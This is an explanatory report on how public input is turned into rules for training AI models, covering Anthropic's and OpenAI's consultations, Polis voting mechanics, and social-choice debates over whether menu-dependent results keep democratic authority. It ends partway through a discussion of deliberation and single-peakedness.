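# Robustness thresholds for public input to AI training

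## How public input is turned into rules for an AI model

Public input to AI training means asking members of the public how an AI model should behave and using their answers to write or revise the rules a developer trains it on. Two large developers have tried this, each consulting about a thousand people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its own study in 2025.

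In both cases people reacted mostly to existing material, a list of statements in one and sets of model responses in the other. Somebody had to write those items, choose among them and decide how to combine the reactions. An equally careful second team would have done some of this differently. If its list would have led to other rules, should the developer still train a model on the rules from the first list?

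A public-input process collects many people's views on how an AI system should behave and turns them into rules or training signals. Its menu is the set of statements, principles or model responses that participants judge. The generator writes these items and may be the participants, the organisers or a language model. In curation, organisers select, reword, merge and remove items before or after people vote. The menu, generator, curation and voting rule all involve design choices, which are decisions the organisers could reasonably have made differently. A stability check compares the result under the chosen design with the results under other defensible designs. The other designs must be defensible because a different result from a rigged menu would teach us little. A robustness threshold is the level of stability a result must reach before it may inform training.

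### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. In the 2023 version, Anthropic wrote a list of short principles, called the constitution. During fine-tuning, the further training of a model that can already produce text, a model compared pairs of responses to the same prompt and picked the one that better fitted a principle. These picks served as the training signal. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that kept this method but drew the principles from public input. The paper describes each step and publishes most of the intermediate material, so outsiders can follow the choices closely.

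The organisers first chose who counted as the public. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the company's tools did not track. The organisers also admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months, because pilots without this filter brought in spam. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but the filter required much more than having heard of it.

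Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements and add statements for others to vote on. The organisers let people add a statement only after they had voted on 30, or on all the available statements if there were fewer than 30. This rule reduced duplicates and nonsense, and it meant that people had read many other statements before they wrote their own.

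The organisers wrote 21 seed statements before the first participant arrived, because people in pilots with an empty list were confused and proposed things outside the scope. Seven of the statements drew directly on Anthropic's constitution. The organisers tagged candidate seeds by type (promoting a behaviour, avoiding one, rights, existential risk, controversial and so on) and aimed for a fairly even spread. Huang and colleagues call this "an inherently subjective exercise".

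Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. Moderation reduced the list to 275 statements, so the average person voted on about one in seven of them. The organisers had set their criteria in advance, following existing Polis guidelines. They removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, they rewrote statements instead of deleting them, for example by expanding "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users. They also made more substantive decisions, such as removing "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model, a 2023 chatbot, could not do so. That statement would be more relevant to a model that can send e-mail.

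Next came the voting rule. Polis places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted (principal components analysis) and then groups people who sit close together (k-means clustering). Here the procedure found two opinion groups. It then gives each statement a score called group-aware consensus, the estimated chance that a member agrees with the statement, multiplied across the groups:

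GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over every group g

The score ranges from 0, when no one agrees in at least one group, to 1, when everyone agrees in every group. Four invented statements, with two groups of equal size, illustrate how the score varies.

| Statement | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Average agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.810 |
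| 2 | 86% | 85% | 85.5% | 0.731 |
| 3 | 98% | 73% | 85.5% | 0.715 |
| 4 | 100% | 40% | 70% | 0.400 |

Statements 2 and 3 have the same overall support, but 3 ranks lower because its support is uneven across the groups. The score is meant to do this, and Huang and colleagues present it as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. A plain vote count, which many people would find equally fair, gives the two statements the same rank. The ranking also depends on the number of groups. With three groups, the formula multiplies three numbers, so every score falls, and statements change places where the third group cuts across the other two.

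The votes did not indicate how long the public constitution should be, so the organisers matched its length to Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's document and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They did this partly to make the two documents comparable and partly to reduce the risk in training, because they had not changed the training algorithms and expected them to work best on a text of similar length and density. The resulting cutoff was a score of 0.723. Scores across all statements ran from 0.04 to 0.96 with a median of 0.70, so the cutoff was near the middle of the list, where small changes in the rule or sampling error can move a statement from one side to the other. Huang and colleagues mention several alternatives: keeping every statement and weighting it by its score during training, choosing another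 threshold, or matching the number of principles instead of ideas. They concede that there was no "true" reference point.

Three people then merged similar statements, working independently and settling differences by consensus. They wanted to keep an idea from gaining weight merely because several participants had submitted it, although Anthropic's own constitution repeats itself and uses the word "harmless" six times. Merging was often clerical, but in one case it removed references to politics. The organisers combined a statement about showing all sides of "a question or political disagreement", another about reflecting "both sides of the political spectrum" and a third about presenting all sides of a situation. The combined version asks for balanced and objective information on "all sides of a situation". Participants had voted only on the original statements.

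In the last step before training, the organisers reworded each statement to fit the template "Choose the response that…", with as few changes as possible, because Constitutional AI needs instructions for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. The template changes the meaning of prohibitions, from a ban to a ranking of responses. A seed statement that the AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty became an instruction to choose the response that "least endorses" them.

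Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring rule, the merging and the rewording "introduce researcher degrees of freedom and potential threats to that validity", meaning the validity of the claim to represent what the public wants. Researcher degrees of freedom are the many small decisions in a study that could each have gone another way. They tried to limit the danger by using a numerical score and independent coders and by changing the wording little. For future work, they suggest sensitivity analyses on these choices, which re-run the analysis under different assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds.

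The researchers were less worried about the seed statements. With 275 statements left after moderation, they thought it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference to the output, since only the first few voters would have been more likely to see them. The published lists allow a partial test. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear, alone or merged with other statements, among the 75 principles of the final constitution, and five of those nine come from the seven that drew on Anthropic's own document. Fewer than half of all statements cleared the threshold, so the seeds had no obvious advantage in the voting. Participants also wrote near-duplicates of several seeds, which suggests that some of these ideas would have come up anyway. But four of the nine, on threatening behaviour, human rights, torture and giving information without confidence in it, entered the constitution without any participant's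 statement merged into them. For those four, at least, the argument about early voters doesn't account for the seeds' direct effect on the result, since the seeds were themselves voted into the constitution.

This also affects one of Anthropic's findings from the experiment. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* reports roughly 50 per cent overlap in concepts and values between the public's 75 principles and its own 58, and gives the human-rights principle as an example of the similarity. Participants did endorse that principle, but it was a seed statement that the organisers had adapted from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues' two examples of conflict between the opinion groups were also seed statements, one favouring the collective good over individual rights and the other individual liberty over collective welfare. Some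 of the agreement and disagreement in the results was therefore over statements that the organisers had supplied.

The team then trained two models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, with the same data, number of training steps and random seeds. The two performed almost identically on a broad knowledge test (72.3 against 72.4 per cent) and on school mathematics (85.6 against 85.2). The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of the BBQ test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when the context leaves a question open. Human raters saw no significant difference in helpfulness, but on harmlessness they preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution by a barely significant margin. In a comparison with opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum.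 Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining more often to give an opinion.

The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, but their published examples suggest that a single principle can affect a model's responses. One principle in the public constitution reads "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers requested a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, and the other model wrote one. This exchange is weak evidence that the principle caused the refusal, but it gives a reason to care which statements fall above or below the 0.723 threshold.

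The experiment compared a public constitution with a developer's constitution, which limits what it can show about stability. A stability check would compare the public constitution with a second one produced by the same people, but with different seeds, another moderator or another cut-off. The experiment did not include such a check.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares that document with the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their native language. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each, rather than judging the Spec itself.

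Here participants ranked a set of model responses that the organisers had fixed beforehand. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, explains that the prompts were synthetic and covered twelve principles of the Spec that people could plausibly see as subjective, such as fairness, empathy, expressing uncertainty, and erotica or gore. The existing rules thus determined which topics came up. A language model generated the responses. According to the August 2025 account, three of the four responses represented different realistic opinions on how best to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. *CoVal* gives a slightly different account, in which a model first generated several points of view on the ideal answer, then wrote responses simulating them, and the researchers picked four at random. Either way, if the response a participant would have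 liked best was not among the four, the ranking records only which of them came nearest.

Participants also gave reasons for their rankings, scored six criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, and could add their own criteria. Unlike the statements contributed on Polis, these added criteria were not shown to other participants, so each was rated only by the person who wrote it.

To compare participants' rankings with the Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank the same four responses according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the Ranker, participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI takes this as broad agreement between the public and its rules,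 and it may well be right. But the Ranker does not apply the Spec neutrally. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves much open, that different models will interpret it differently, and that earlier training on human preferences probably affects the Ranker's interpretation. That last point matters most for the 80 per cent figure, because a ranker that has already learned what people tend to like will agree with them more often, whatever the Spec contains.

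The researchers then derived changes to the Spec in two ways. In the fully automated loop, a reasoning model examined cases where participants and Ranker disagreed, proposed amendments, reran Ranker with the amended text, and kept the amendments that raised agreement. In the human-first loop, a researcher read the data and drafted amendments, and a reasoning model then judged whether participants' written justifications supported each one, contradicted it or were unrelated to it. The human-first loop picked up subtler preferences that the automated loop missed, for instance that participants would want a model to attend to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but it does not scale to larger numbers of participants. OpenAI reviewed proposals from both loops internally, adopting some and deferring or setting aside others.

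Some of the limitations OpenAI lists look like untested design choices. The preselected prompts shaped the feedback. The results of the automated loop can change with the base model, and OpenAI recommends research on how much. Participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing, say, permission for erotica against the safety of children. The researchers also did not show participants the final proposals, so the researchers' interpretation may not match what people meant. Anthropic's experiment had a similar gap, since nobody voted on the merged principles. The gap is wider in OpenAI's case because its proposed amendments are general rules inferred from rankings of particular answers, while Anthropic's merged principles stay close to sentences that people endorsed.

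OpenAI's work includes some partial stability checks. The researchers ran the automated loop in two versions, one giving the model large batches of conversations and the other a single conversation at a time, and found substantial overlap between the proposals. Hitzig and colleagues provide a more exact comparison with two versions of their data, both made after language-model classifiers had removed unusable criteria. The full version retains about 15 criteria per prompt, including contradictory ones. For the core version, language models and human reviewers rewrote and merged the criteria and selected at most four that were highly rated and compatible.

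The second step involves heavy curation. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the relevant Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version leaves out both requests but keeps the advice to use simple analogies. Even so, the distillation appears to have changed little. When Hitzig and colleagues used both versions to score new responses, the two agreed on about 90 per cent of pairwise orderings, and each matched the crowd's aggregate ordering in about three comparisons out of four.

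The evidence is narrow, however. The test covered 140 prompts with three responses each, and two of the three were rewrites of the response that the crowd had already ranked first. It shows that one form of curation hardly mattered for one menu of responses, but the result could differ with another menu. Hitzig and colleagues write that different prompts, populations and aggregation choices lead to different rubrics (sets of criteria) and different scores. They also suggest an easy further check, which is to remove a disputed criterion and see whether the ranking of models still holds.

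### What developers do with public input now

Neither study has so far become a regular channel from the public to a model's rules. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* presents the 2023 process as an attempt to explore how democratic processes can influence AI development. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, instead lists named Anthropic staff, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as its authors, and thanks external reviewers. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that there were more than a dozen reviewers, including a California judge, a Vatican official and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Zittrain noted that Anthropic has been open that the document is not a constitution in the sense of one "flowing from the governed". Expert review can improve a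 text, but it differs from a public-input process because it collects only a few opinions and the company decides what to do with each. Microsoft published a document of the same type, a "humanist AI code of conduct", on 14 September 2026.

When it revised the Model Spec in February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wrote that it wanted to consider much broader public input in future. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in. The latest revision, dated 29 October 2026, reorganises the Spec around five values. OpenAI treats being faithful to what people intend as the foundation; the other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026),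 OpenAI says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model. OpenAI also says current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

The form of these documents has also changed, which makes it harder to limit the effects of the choices made in the two studies. In 2023, Anthropic's constitution was a list of one-line instructions, so the organisers could fit a public statement into a template and use it in training almost word for word. The 2026 constitution is 84 pages long, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes it as an extended explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways. OpenAI's October revision likewise removed much of the Spec's detailed style guidance. A vote on short statements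 can still inform texts like these, but someone at the company must decide which passage a statement affects and how much to change it, and two careful drafters could easily write different passages from the same votes.

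## How much results change when the process is designed differently

Most of the evidence on how much design choices change results comes from outside AI training. The largest body of it concerns Polis, the voting platform that Anthropic's organisers adapted in 2023.

### Polis conversations

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected the voting records of 271 Polis conversations and analysed 119 that had at least 100 participants and a clear voting period. These 119 contain about 6.9 million votes. The median conversation drew 332 participants and 128 statements, so Anthropic's, with about a thousand people, was larger than most. Gelauff did not re-run any conversation with other statements or another moderator. The study therefore shows where the platform and the organisers had room to affect the result, but it measures how much a different choice would have changed the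 output only for the number of opinion groups.

Participants in Polis do not choose what they vote on. The software shows one statement at a time and draws it at random, with a weight for each statement:

weight = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes the statement has received, a and p are the shares of "agree" and "pass" votes (slightly smoothed so they never reach 0 or 1), and E is the statement's distance from the centre of the opinion map, which is large for statements that divide people. The last term favours new statements, falling from 9 at the start to 2 after fifteen votes. Agreement raises the weight but disagreement does not, so participants see popular statements far more often. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejected, if E is the same for both. After thirty votes, the ratio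 is 961. A few early passes can also keep most later participants from seeing a statement.

Polis did not always use this formula. It gave all statements equal weight until January 2018, and a bug had the same effect from March 2025 to July 2026. Two organisers who ran the same conversation, one in 2024 and the other in 2025, would have shown participants different statements without choosing to. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from the different periods to measure the effect of routing, but leaves this to later work.

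Organisers also differ widely in the seed statements they supply at the start. All but one of the 119 conversations had them, with a median of 23, close to Anthropic's 21, and they made up as much as 77 per cent of the final list. Majorities of voters agreed with 70 per cent of the seeds and 84 per cent of the statements that participants wrote. One explanation Gelauff considers is that people who have mostly seen agreeable statements write more of them, but the records aren't enough to tell whether this is right.

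In 59 of the 115 conversations with a known moderation policy, new statements stayed hidden until the organisers approved them. In the others, statements appeared at once and the organisers could remove them later. Across all conversations, organisers rejected nearly half of the statements that participants submitted, but a few large conversations dominate that figure and the typical share was much lower. When organisers remove a statement late, Polis ignores the votes already cast on it, which affected about 181,000 votes in these records. Rejected statements had drawn more passes than comparable ones but not significantly more disagreement. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that moderators mostly removed unclear or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones.

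Fewer than half of the statements that participants submitted received a vote from anyone else. Here too the large conversations drive the total, and in the median conversation the share was nearly 90 per cent. In conversations with a short list, the median participant voted on 93 per cent of the available statements; in open-ended ones, on 15 per cent. The number of votes per person hardly differed between the two kinds (33 against 27), and people spent the same time, a little under four minutes. Anthropic's conversation resembles the open-ended kind, as the average person voted on about one statement in seven. Across all conversations, 10 per cent more statements went with only about 2 per cent more votes per person. If that relation is causal, organisers who admit twice as many statements get little more than half as many votes on each.

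The study's clearest measurement is of the number of opinion groups. Polis always divides participants into two to five groups, so it cannot find that they form a single group. It recalculates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous opinion map, group centres and group count. The result therefore also depends on the order of the votes and on when the organisers removed a statement. The exported files preserve only the last state, so Gelauff could not reconstruct the reported groups from them. Gelauff instead grouped the final votes afresh, within Polis's own limits, and compared the number of groups.

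| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recalculated from the final votes (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10.7% |

The two group counts agree in 70 of 112 conversations. The recalculation gave more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the new counts are more correct. Random starting values explain almost none of these differences. In a separate test on 180 conversations, changing the starting values left the grouping identical in 97.8 per cent of cases.

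The number of groups affects AI rules because group-aware consensus multiplies agreement across groups. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, which had two groups, a statement with equal support in both needed about 85 per cent agreement in each to reach the cutoff of 0.723. With three groups, it would have needed about 90 per cent in each. The organisers would presumably have lowered the cutoff to keep 95 ideas, but the order of the statements could still have changed. Gelauff did not calculate consensus scores, so we do not know how many statements would typically change places.

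### Committees of language models

Language models now do part of the work in public-input processes, as in OpenAI's automated loop, so their stability matters too. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested the stability of committees consisting of five instances of a language model. Each committee discussed a policy case for 20 rounds and then recommended one of three options. The 12 cases covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance.

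In the main experiment, Shimao and colleagues removed all randomness, so the same text always gave the same result. They gave the committee 20 versions of each case: the original, ten rewordings by a language model, and nine versions that changed only the formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options. The final recommendation still changed "often". They define fragility as the share of the 20 versions that did not lead to the most common recommendation. With three options, it can be at most 0.65, when the recommendations are spread as evenly as possible. They plot fragility for each case but give no overall rate. The four most fragile cases were about health, income, speech and climate.

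They also tracked how far the versions drifted apart during the discussion. In every round each model assigned weights to the three options, and the researchers averaged these into one committee position, p̄. The average distance between R runs in round t is

D(t) = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ ‖p̄ᵢ(t) − p̄ⱼ(t)‖, summed over all pairs of runs i < j

and the growth rate λ is the slope of log D(t) from round 3 to round 20. A positive λ means that the runs move apart. It was positive in nearly all cases. When the same models judged once, without any discussion, the recommendation was often less sensitive to the wording, so discussion seems to amplify differences that the wording introduces.

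A second set of runs used commercial models with identical text and a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of 0. In one health case, λ was 0.022 for a committee of five GPT-4.1-mini instances and 0.095 for a committee of models from several developers. Over the 17 rounds, these rates multiply the initial gap by about 1.5 and 5. Giving the members roles such as chair raised λ to 0.054 in the uniform committee but lowered it to 0.052 in the mixed one, so more diversity did not always reduce stability. Limiting the models' memory to the last 3 arguments instead of 15 reduced λ in all four cases tested.

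The main experiment used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and varied only how the case was presented, keeping the options and voting logic the same. No members of the public took part, so the results do not show how people would react to similar rewordings. They do give organisers who use models to merge or summarise public input a reason to repeat those steps with reworded instructions, even if the models run at a temperature of 0.

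### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, is a Google DeepMind system from 2024 that writes statements people with different views can agree on. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then writes candidate group statements, for instance 32 of them. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each candidate, and the system turns these predictions into a ranking for each person. It combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. Participants see either the winner or a few of the top candidates, which they rank themselves.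 They then write critiques, and the system generates and ranks a new set of statements that takes the critiques into account.

Participants vote on candidate statements that the system has already narrowed down by predicting their votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences among the candidates instead of asking for them. In the original experiments, participants in groups of up to five endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators. This is good evidence that the method finds acceptable statements, but it doesn't show whether a different set of candidates would have led to the same final statement.

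There are reasons to expect results to depend somewhat on how the process is designed. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. But an election can only choose among the candidate statements it is given, and the original system did nothing to make these diverse or representative beyond preventing exact repeats. The choice of prediction model also matters. A relatively small and dated model trained on people's rankings predicted preferences better than a large, state-of-the-art model without that training.

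Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, varied the number of candidates from 1 to 50. They had a newer model, Gemma 2 9B, generate statements from participants' written opinions on five issues. To score a statement, they gave a language model one participant's opinion and measured how improbable the statement was as an expression of that opinion. They kept the worst value in the group, so a lower score means a better fit for the least satisfied member. They compared against a simpler method, best-of-N, which generates N statements and keeps the one with the best score.

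| Candidates | Habermas Machine, mean score | Best-of-N, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.54 | 18.59 |
| 5 | 17.11 | 9.75 |
| 10 | 17.38 | 9.03 |
| 20 | 19.61 | 6.92 |
| 50 | 15.55 | 7.43 |

Blair and Larson found "no clear improvement" for the Habermas Machine as the number of candidates grows. The scores also vary a lot between issues and runs, with standard deviations of 4.5 to 8.4. The gains of best-of-N are less impressive than they look, because that method selects on the same score that the table reports. The Habermas Machine may still be unstable, since ten candidates and fifty could produce quite different statements with the same score, and Blair and Larson did not compare the winning texts. The scores also come from models, and Blair and Larson called the correlation between the underlying signal and ratings by 42 people "still somewhat low".

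The evidence on how results depend on the model that writes the candidate statements is even weaker. In another test by Blair and Larson, where lower scores are better, statements from the original system, which used a specially trained Chinchilla model, averaged 15.69, and those from a version built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 9.67. Blair and Larson suggest that the different writing model may explain the gap. But Llama also did the scoring, which probably favoured text that Llama had written, and the two versions differed in other ways. Changing the measure can even reverse a ranking. One of Blair and Larson's own search methods scored much better than the Habermas Machine (8.01 against 17.11) but did slightly worse when GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on each participant's behalf.

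### Repeated processes on AI behaviour

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeated a public-input process on AI behaviour with a different menu, generator or moderator. The comparison of full and core criteria in OpenAI's CoVal data repeated one step of curation on the same prompts and responses. *Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes continually revising a model's constitution with public participation, uses a simulation to study when such a process remains stable. The simulation varied the share of bad actors in the population and the developer's share of committee seats. Its results depend heavily on the assumed probabilities, and the proposal leaves repeated training runs to future work.

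The size of the effect for AI rules is therefore unknown. It may be small, since members of the public often suggest the same ideas and a developer may end up with much the same principles whichever list it starts from, but it could be large on the contested topics where public input would be most useful. The Polis figures cannot settle this, because a different number of opinion groups may not change which principles pass the cutoff, and different principles may not change a trained model's behaviour. Nobody appears to have measured either step.

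### Five sources of change

The ways in which a result could have come out differently fall under sampling of people, menu, generator, curation and voting rule.

Sampling of people covers who takes part and when. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 language models. The models' ranking varied with the person, the context and the group, and average scores hid minority preferences. According to OpenAI's *democratic inputs to ai grant program update*, many of the funded teams found that public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". A larger sample reduces variation due to chance but does not correct for biased recruitment or for anything under the other four headings.

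The menu includes the full list of items and the subset each person sees. Polis's routing formula and the choice of prompts in OpenAI's study are choices about the menu.

How the options are generated affects their range, even when the organisers' instructions stay the same. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that training methods struggle to learn how people's preferences differ when the responses people compare are too alike. Prompting the model for varied responses covered people's values significantly better. Model errors can also undermine formal guarantees. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) builds on a method that uses language models to write a short list of statements that proportionally represents a population. In an earlier pilot with hundreds of participants, that method produced five statements on chatbot personalisation.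 It guaranteed a statement to every sufficiently large and like-minded group, but only if the model predicted people's agreement perfectly and always found the best statement. Boehmer and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as the model makes more errors. They also noticed that GPT-4o often wrote less than the word limit allowed, which in effect removes longer statements from consideration.

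Some curation is hard to detect. Polis organisers cannot edit a statement, so to change the wording they must reject it and submit a new one. Gelauff found that 9.8 per cent of the statements organisers added during a conversation closely resembled an earlier participant's statement, while only 0.2 per cent resembled a later one. The difference suggests that organisers do reword participants' statements, although the records do not show whether any particular match is a rewording.

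The voting rule, which includes the number of opinion groups, the consensus score and the cutoff, turns the reactions into a result. Gelauff describes a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) that compared summaries produced by different methods. Participants felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, than by the one from Polis. A change of voting rule is also the easiest to test, because organisers can apply another rule to the votes they already have, whereas a new menu usually needs new votes.

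## Whether a result that depends on the menu still has democratic authority

A result has democratic authority when the way people arrived at it gives even those who disagree a reason to accept it. Political theorists have argued since the 1980s about whether a vote keeps that authority if a different agenda would have produced a different winner. Their answers lead to quite different standards for how much the rules drawn from public input to AI training may change with the menu.

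### How the order of votes can pick the winner

Suppose three people must decide what an AI model should do when a user asks for its view on a contested political question. It could give an opinion, present several sides or decline.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Opinion | Sides | Decline |
| Ben | Sides | Decline | Opinion |
| Chen | Decline | Opinion | Sides |

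Each ranking makes sense on its own. Chen, for example, would rather the model stayed out of politics but, if it answers, prefers a frank opinion to a balanced summary. Ana and Chen prefer an opinion to several sides, Ana and Ben prefer several sides to declining, and Ben and Chen prefer declining to an opinion. Whatever the group picks, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in the eighteenth century. This group has no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that no majority would swap for another.

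Now an organiser puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion or sides | Opinion | Opinion or decline | Decline |
| Sides or decline | Sides | Sides or opinion | Opinion |
| Decline or opinion | Decline | Decline or sides | Sides |

The option held back until last wins every time. An organiser who knows the rankings can therefore make any of the three options win, even though everyone has an equal vote at every stage. Even a thousand people, split into three nearly equal camps with these rankings, would produce the same cycle, with majorities of about two-thirds.

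When three voters rank three options, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or one in eighteen. If every ranking is equally likely, cycles become more common with more voters or options, but real opinions may cluster in ways that make cycles much rarer.

### Riker's argument

The American political scientist William Riker concluded from such cases, in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), that voting cannot reveal what the people want. He defined populism by two claims that assume it can: that policy ought to be what the people want, and that people are free when their wishes are law. Kurrild-Klitgaard's *Empirical social choice* lists three kinds of instability at the centre of the research that followed Riker: majority cycles, results that change with the voting method, and manipulation.

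*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives a small example in which two reasonable voting methods pick different winners from the same votes, even though majority preferences don't form a cycle. Four voters rank a over b over c, two rank b over c over a, and one ranks c over b over a. Option a has the most first places, four out of seven. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, b wins by nine points to eight.

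The last step in Riker's argument concerns manipulation. Someone who controls the agenda can exploit a cycle, and voters can misstate their preferences. Riker thought such manipulation was common but hard to spot. *Liberalism Against Populism*, in a passage that the critical essay *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* quotes, calls even unmanipulated outcomes meaningless because nobody can tell them from manipulated ones. Riker concluded that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". He still accepted a modest kind of democracy, which he called liberalism, in which elections let voters remove officials and nobody treats the result as the voice of the people.

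In a later book, *Agenda Formation* (1993), Riker wrote about the menu itself. As *An Intellectual Odyssey* quotes him, politicians form the set of issues that people consider out of a "misty swamp" of possible subjects. The organisers of a public-input process do much the same when they write seed statements and moderate the rest. Unlike Riker's historical politicians, they can repeat the process with another menu. A stability check can then show whether the agenda made a difference, which Riker thought nobody could know.

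### Replies to Riker

In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) challenged the factual premise by re-examining Riker's historical cases, including the election of Lincoln. He argued that the evidence does not support the supposed cycles, and concluded that cycling and agenda control are too rare and too easy to remedy to discredit democracy.

Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, agrees that Riker drew the wrong conclusion but thinks Mackie overstates the case, partly because "cycle" has two meanings. In the static sense, a cycle is a fact about preferences, as with Ana, Ben and Chen. In the dynamic sense, it is a group that keeps replacing one decision with another. Mackie cited laboratory committees that settled on a decision as evidence against the theory, but the researchers had designed those experiments so that no Condorcet winner existed. A group can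 therefore settle on a decision even when a majority would prefer something else. This matters for public input because a process that runs once always ends in a settled result.

How common static cycles are depends partly on how many ways the options vary. On a single scale, such as a tax rate, people often have single-peaked preferences, meaning that they have a favourite point and like other points less the further away they are. The median person's favourite then beats every alternative. When the options vary in two or more ways, like the shares of a budget, the same kind of preferences almost never produces a Condorcet winner. Ingham concedes that cycles may still be rare but finds the evidence inconclusive, because the main studies of real voters cover short lists of options. Rules for an AI model involve trade-offs among candour, caution, privacy and much else, so they may resemble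 a budget more than a tax rate.

In *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986), Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn argued that Riker's case against populism also undermines the liberalism he proposed instead. If we can't learn what people want from votes, we can't learn it from a vote that removes an official. They also considered reading votes as judgements about which policy is right instead of as reports of preference. Votes are then stronger or weaker evidence, and an unstable result may still be meaningful.

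John Dryzek and Christian List (2003) looked for a remedy in discussion before the vote. They argued that it can bring preferences closer to single-peaked, because people who still disagree about what to do may come to agree on what the disagreement is about. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this on thirteen issues from nine Deliberative Polls. In these events, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers again. The researchers measured

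S = m / n

where n is the number of participants and m is the largest number whose rankings are single-peaked along one shared ordering of the options. In the example above, Ana and Ben fit the line opinion–sides–decline and Chen does not, so S is 2/3, the lowest possible value for three options without ties.

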